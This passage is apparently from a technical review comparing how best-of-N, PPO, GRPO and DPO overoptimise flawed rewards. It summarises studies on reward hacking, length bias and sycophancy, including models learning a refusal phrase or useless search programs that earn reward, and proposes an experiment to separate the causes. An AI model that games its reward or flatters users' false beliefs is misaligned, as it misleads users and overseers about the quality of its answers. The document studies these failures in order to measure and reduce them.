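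Even when the reward, reference and λ are all the same, the shortfall may be too large for the bound to be useful. The bound guarantees that the failure appears in the other policy only if q is above 1 − exp(−ε/λ). In Apple's safety test, best-of-10,000 was within an estimated 3.3 nats of the tilted policy with λ = 0.01, so it is only guaranteed to share failures that occur in more than 96% of that policy's responses. The best GRPO run was at least 22 nats from the tilted policy with λ = 0.02. At that distance, the GRPO model could avoid a failure completely without violating the bound, even if the failure occurred in all but three in 10 billion of the tilted policy's responses.

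## Do methods trained on the same reward fail alike in experiments?

In Apple's tests, PPO, GRPO and DPO ended up so far below the frontier that closeness to a common optimum cannot explain any failures they share. The methods may instead fail alike because they optimise the same flawed reward, learn from the same biased preference data, or start from the same reference policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left reward hacking out of their experiments, so the evidence comes from other studies, most of which measured either the gold reward or one kind of failure.

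### Gold reward under best-of-N and PPO

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements, using GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised against the proxies with best-of-N and with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

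Under both methods the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL(π‖π0), the gains in gold reward fitted these formulas:

best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)

PPO: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b shrinks as the proxy reward model gets larger. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then found that it held up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

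The formulas imply that best-of-N's gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. PPO's gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward.

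PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. At first PPO had less gold reward than best-of-N at the same proxy score, but later it peaked higher. A flaw in the proxy explains this similarity better than closeness to the optimum does, because both methods were selecting for the same errors. Closeness to the optimum is a poor explanation because, by the shortfall identity, if two policies have the same proxy reward, the one that uses 10 more nats is also 10 nats further from the tilted policy with that reward.

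Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, bringing the policy nearer to the frontier, but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

These experiments compare average gold reward, which can hide different failures. One model might lose a point of gold reward because its answers are too long, and another because it makes things up.

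### The point at which selection starts to hurt

Khalaf and colleagues call the setting with the highest true reward the "hacking threshold". Suppose that a response's true reward equals its percentile under the proxy, except that the top 5% of responses exploit a flaw and are worth nothing. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

N/(N+1) · 0.95^(N+1).

It rises from 0.45 at N = 1 to 0.62 at N = 4, then falls to 0.006 at N = 100. A policy tilted by the percentile peaks at 0.59, when λ is about 0.22. At these peaks, 19% of the best-of-N responses and 21% of the tilted policy's responses exploit the flaw, so a developer who stops there still gets many failures from either method.

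Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem is too general, but it does hold if the true reward has at most one turning point as a function of the percentile. For a counterexample, suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 60th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-N, the expected true reward rises to 0.57 at N = 4, falls to 0.29 at N = 25, and then climbs towards 1. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, searches for the setting at which the expected true reward stops changing, so in this example it could return N = 4.

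In the main experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The researchers trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, with 25% label noise in some runs. In runs with overoptimisation, the gold reward fell once best-of-N or best-of-Poisson passed a threshold. Soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. In other runs, the proxy was misaligned with the gold reward from the start, and the best choice was not to optimise.

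All these methods reweight the same responses using the same scores, and they are close to one another when the reward is a percentile. Their similar declines could therefore come from a shared flaw or from closeness to one optimum. An experiment that changes the reward model is more informative.

Aminian and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to answer prompts designed to elicit harmful text, and selected among up to 256 responses with either a strong or a weak reward model. An AI judge provided the true reward. With the weak reward model, harmlessness under ordinary best-of-N fell at large N, and soft selection reduced the decline. Only the reward model differed between the two conditions, so this is good evidence that the reward caused the failure. But the effect was small. Harmlessness scores stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52 with the weak model, while they ranged from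 about 0.50 to 0.85 with the strong one.

Their theory bounds the regret, which is how far a method's expected true reward falls below the highest possible one. For soft best-of-N, with both rewards expressed as percentiles, the regret is at most

e_λ·(√C_r + √C_g) + √(2·log(1 + (C_r − 1)/N)) + λ·log C_g.

C_r is one divided by the reference's probability of giving the response the proxy scores highest, and C_g is the same for the truly best response. The error e_λ measures how wrong the proxy is on the reference's responses, with more weight on large errors when λ is small. The second term comes from drawing a limited number of samples, and the third comes from choosing softly among them. Ordinary best-of-N has no third term, but its e_λ is the largest error on any response. The bound can therefore be smaller for a softer choice when the proxy makes a few large errors, but it is smaller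 for best-of-N when the proxy is perfect.

The bound is too loose to predict failure rates. If the reference gives each of the two favourite responses a probability of 1 in 1,000, the first term exceeds the largest possible regret, which is 1, whenever e_λ is above 0.016. Aminian and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret, but it falls as the proxy's errors grow, so it cannot show that those errors must cause a loss.

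### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results can follow the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and model size, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

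The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well, and that is the form of their best-of-N formula. So the shape of the curve does not show that DPO and PPO fail for the same reason.

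Rafailov and colleagues argue that the cause may differ between PPO and DPO. PPO can exploit a reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses, whereas DPO's loss leaves the probability of unseen responses undetermined, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C. They tested this on a small artificial task with a single preference between two sequences. All three methods lowered the probability of the two sequences they had been trained on and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, even though no faulty score had made those sequences attractive.

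Shared data could still explain part of the resemblance, because any method that learns from comparisons has limited information about quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* makes this precise in a simple model. Each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy that has seen M comparisons and has a KL budget of K nats can then gain at most

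σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof does not depend on the training method. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so a method can at best choose well among the relevant responses it has seen. If pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and increasing the budget beyond 7.6 nats does not raise it. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.45 standard deviations.

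Real reward models generalise to responses they have not seen, so the limit does not apply to them exactly. It still predicts the pattern described earlier, in which gold reward grew as the square root of log M under both best-of-N and tilting. With noiseless labels and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this relation explained at least 97% of the variation in peak gold reward for every proxy size. Both methods chose from the same 8,192 responses per prompt, so some agreement is likely. The results show that the amount of data matters under both methods, but not whether the two make the same mistakes.

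### Length

Length bias is only loosely a shared failure, because it can go in either direction. Rafailov and colleagues cite a finding by Park and colleagues that DPO amplifies a preference for long answers in its data. They then measured how well a response's length predicted its change in log-probability. Length was a better predictor for small models and for models with small KL budgets, which suggests that a model with little capacity to change relies on simple features. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not stop overoptimisation, so length was not the only fault.

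GRPO can produce the opposite failure. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), GRPO's answers to reasoning problems became shorter as the KL penalty fell, sometimes with no reasoning at all. The paper attributes this to how GRPO averages its loss within each response, which gives each token in a short successful answer more credit than a token in a long one. The reward also matters, because answers without reasoning could still earn it, and giving more weight to the answer's format countered the problem.

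The BoNBoN experiments provide a more direct comparison, because one reward model ranked the samples for every method. DPO and IPO models trained on the same samples as BoNBoN models wrote much longer responses at comparable win rates. With the reward and data held constant, the loss functions can explain this difference, since only BoNBoN's includes supervised training on the best response.

### Sycophancy

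Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, seems to come partly from the preference data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to score agreement highly, and DPO can learn the same preference directly from the choices.

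Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes the problem worse. Let g be 1 if a response endorses the false belief and 0 if it does not. For the tilted policy, the change in the rate of sycophancy follows from the earlier covariance formula, with g in place of r′. For best-of-N, when ties are negligible, the change is

N·Cov_π0( g, u^(N−1) ),

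where u is the response's percentile. In both cases sycophancy increases if agreeing responses are overrepresented among those with high rewards. For a weak tilt, this means that agreement has a higher average reward than correction.

The two conditions are similar but not the same. In the earlier example with three responses, suppose that the worst and best responses by reward endorse the user's false belief and the middle one corrects it. The reference policy agrees with the user 80% of the time. Best-of-4 agrees only 50% of the time, while the tilted policy with the same KL divergence of 0.425 nats agrees 81% of the time. Most agreeing samples from the reference policy are the worst response, so best-of-4 selects them less often. The tilted policy agrees more often because it gives extra weight to the best response, which has a very high reward. With N = 50, best-of-N usually finds that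 response and agrees 92% of the time. Methods with the same reward, reference policy and KL budget can therefore have different rates of sycophancy.

The size of the increase depends on the reference policy. The tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by the average of exp(r/λ) among agreeing responses divided by its average among the others. If this ratio is 3, the tilt raises a 50% agreement rate to 75%, but a 1% rate to only 2.9%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost disappears when the reference is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes.

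In their experiments, the reward often favoured agreement, and whether it did predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. Their formulas describe best-of-N exactly, but they describe RLHF only if training reaches the tilted policy, which it did not in Apple's tests. As a remedy, they derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above the reference policy's rate while changing the optimal policy as little as possible in KL divergence.

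### One reward, several training algorithms

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three algorithms on models that answer questions about images. Besides GRPO, it tested RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping and sampling. In an extreme test, one exact refusal phrase earned a reward of 5 and every other response earned −1. Without a penalty, the best policy for all three algorithms is to give that phrase every time.

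A larger AI model judged what share of responses showed reward hacking. The rate was 48–53% for GRPO and 67–68% for RLOO at every model size tested. For DAPO it was 67.2% with 2 billion parameters, 48.5% with 4 billion and 45.5% with 8 billion. All three algorithms produced reward hacking, but their rates differed by up to about 20 percentage points, and their ranking changed with model size.

The reward had an effect of similar size. In a separate test with the 2-billion-parameter model, a reward that checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusals led to hacking in 42.6% of responses. Adding a check against reference answers reduced this to 25.5%. In several settings, hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen during training than among responses overall. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures rather than only preserving those of the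 starting model.

The comparison did not match the algorithms on reward or KL divergence. RLOO reached high rewards fastest and GRPO slowest, so GRPO may have hacked less partly because it had optimised less. Best-of-N would probably behave very differently under the same reward, because it can make the refusal phrase at most N times as likely as under the reference, while reinforcement learning can make it the usual answer. The same limit protects the diversity of best-of-N's output, since it cannot concentrate on one response that the reference rarely gives.

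*ProRetrieval* (2026), which trains a model to write search programs, compares methods with more closely matched performance. On an online shopping task, GRPO peaked at 0.809 and DAPO at 0.808. GRPO's performance declined after step 550 and fell sharply by step 1,200, as the model found valid but useless programs that received reward. DAPO remained stable. Neither algorithm failed on an email task. *ProRetrieval* attributes DAPO's stability to its sampling, which keeps responses varied, and its clipping, which it describes as limiting increases in probability. The second reason is doubtful, because DAPO's clipping sets a higher limit on increases than on decreases.

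Which algorithm fails also depends on the model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared GRPO, DPO and A2C, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a critic. On one base model, A2C's proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell, and GRPO stayed mostly stable. On Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO showed sustained hacking but A2C did not. DPO had a lower proxy reward than GRPO on that model but a much higher win rate, about 74%. On Qwen3-4B, neither A2C nor GRPO showed sustained hacking.

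There is also some evidence that a strong KL penalty makes models share the failures of their reference policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies tasks in which a checker accepts both correct answers and hacks. A policy that shares parameters across prompts can learn to hack less or more than policies trained separately for each prompt. With plain gradient descent, the shared policy's hacking rate ranged from 5% to 100% across conditions. In one condition where training had reduced hacking, a stronger KL penalty cancelled the improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty restored the base model's mix of correct answers and hacks among the accepted responses, as tilting does for responses with equal rewards.

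### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies measures specific failures across best-of-N, PPO, GRPO and DPO with the same reward model and at equal reward and KL. Such an experiment could start from Apple's set-up, which already has an estimated frontier. For a fair comparison, the reward model would have to label DPO's preference pairs. The researchers would also need to define each failure independently of the reward, for example as endorsing a false claim.

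They could then change one factor at a time:

| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to one optimum | Reduce the shortfall while keeping the proxy reward equal | Failure rates move towards those of the tilted policy |
| Same flawed reward | Use a reward model with different errors, trained on the same comparisons | Failures change in every method |
| Same data | Relabel the comparisons so that the failure no longer wins more often | The failure becomes rarer in every method, whichever reward model is used |
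| Same reference policy | Start from a model that rarely fails in this way, with the same reward | The failure becomes rarer in every method |

Changing the reward model also moves the optimum, so the second test must include policies with large shortfalls. If the failures of PPO and DPO models far from both optima still change with the reward, closeness to the optimum cannot explain the change. Fisch and colleagues set a precedent for the third test in their reward-distillation experiments, where they varied how often the longer summary was preferred.

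The researchers would need about 2,200 independent responses from each policy to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 7% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to train each method several times, since two of Apple's GRPO runs with identical listed settings differed noticeably in reward.

Another test needs no extra training. Best-of-N and tilting do not change the reference policy's failure rate at each level of reward, so researchers can reweight the reference's responses to match a trained model's reward distribution and calculate the failure rate that this predicts. Suppose the reference fails in 10% of its medium-reward responses and 30% of its high-reward ones, and the trained model gives 40% medium-reward and 60% high-reward responses. The predicted failure rate is 22%. If the trained model fails 35% of the time, the reward and the reference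 policy account for 22 points, and the other 13 come from changes that training made among responses with similar rewards. Comparing this remainder across PPO, GRPO and DPO would show whether the algorithms add the same failures or different ones.
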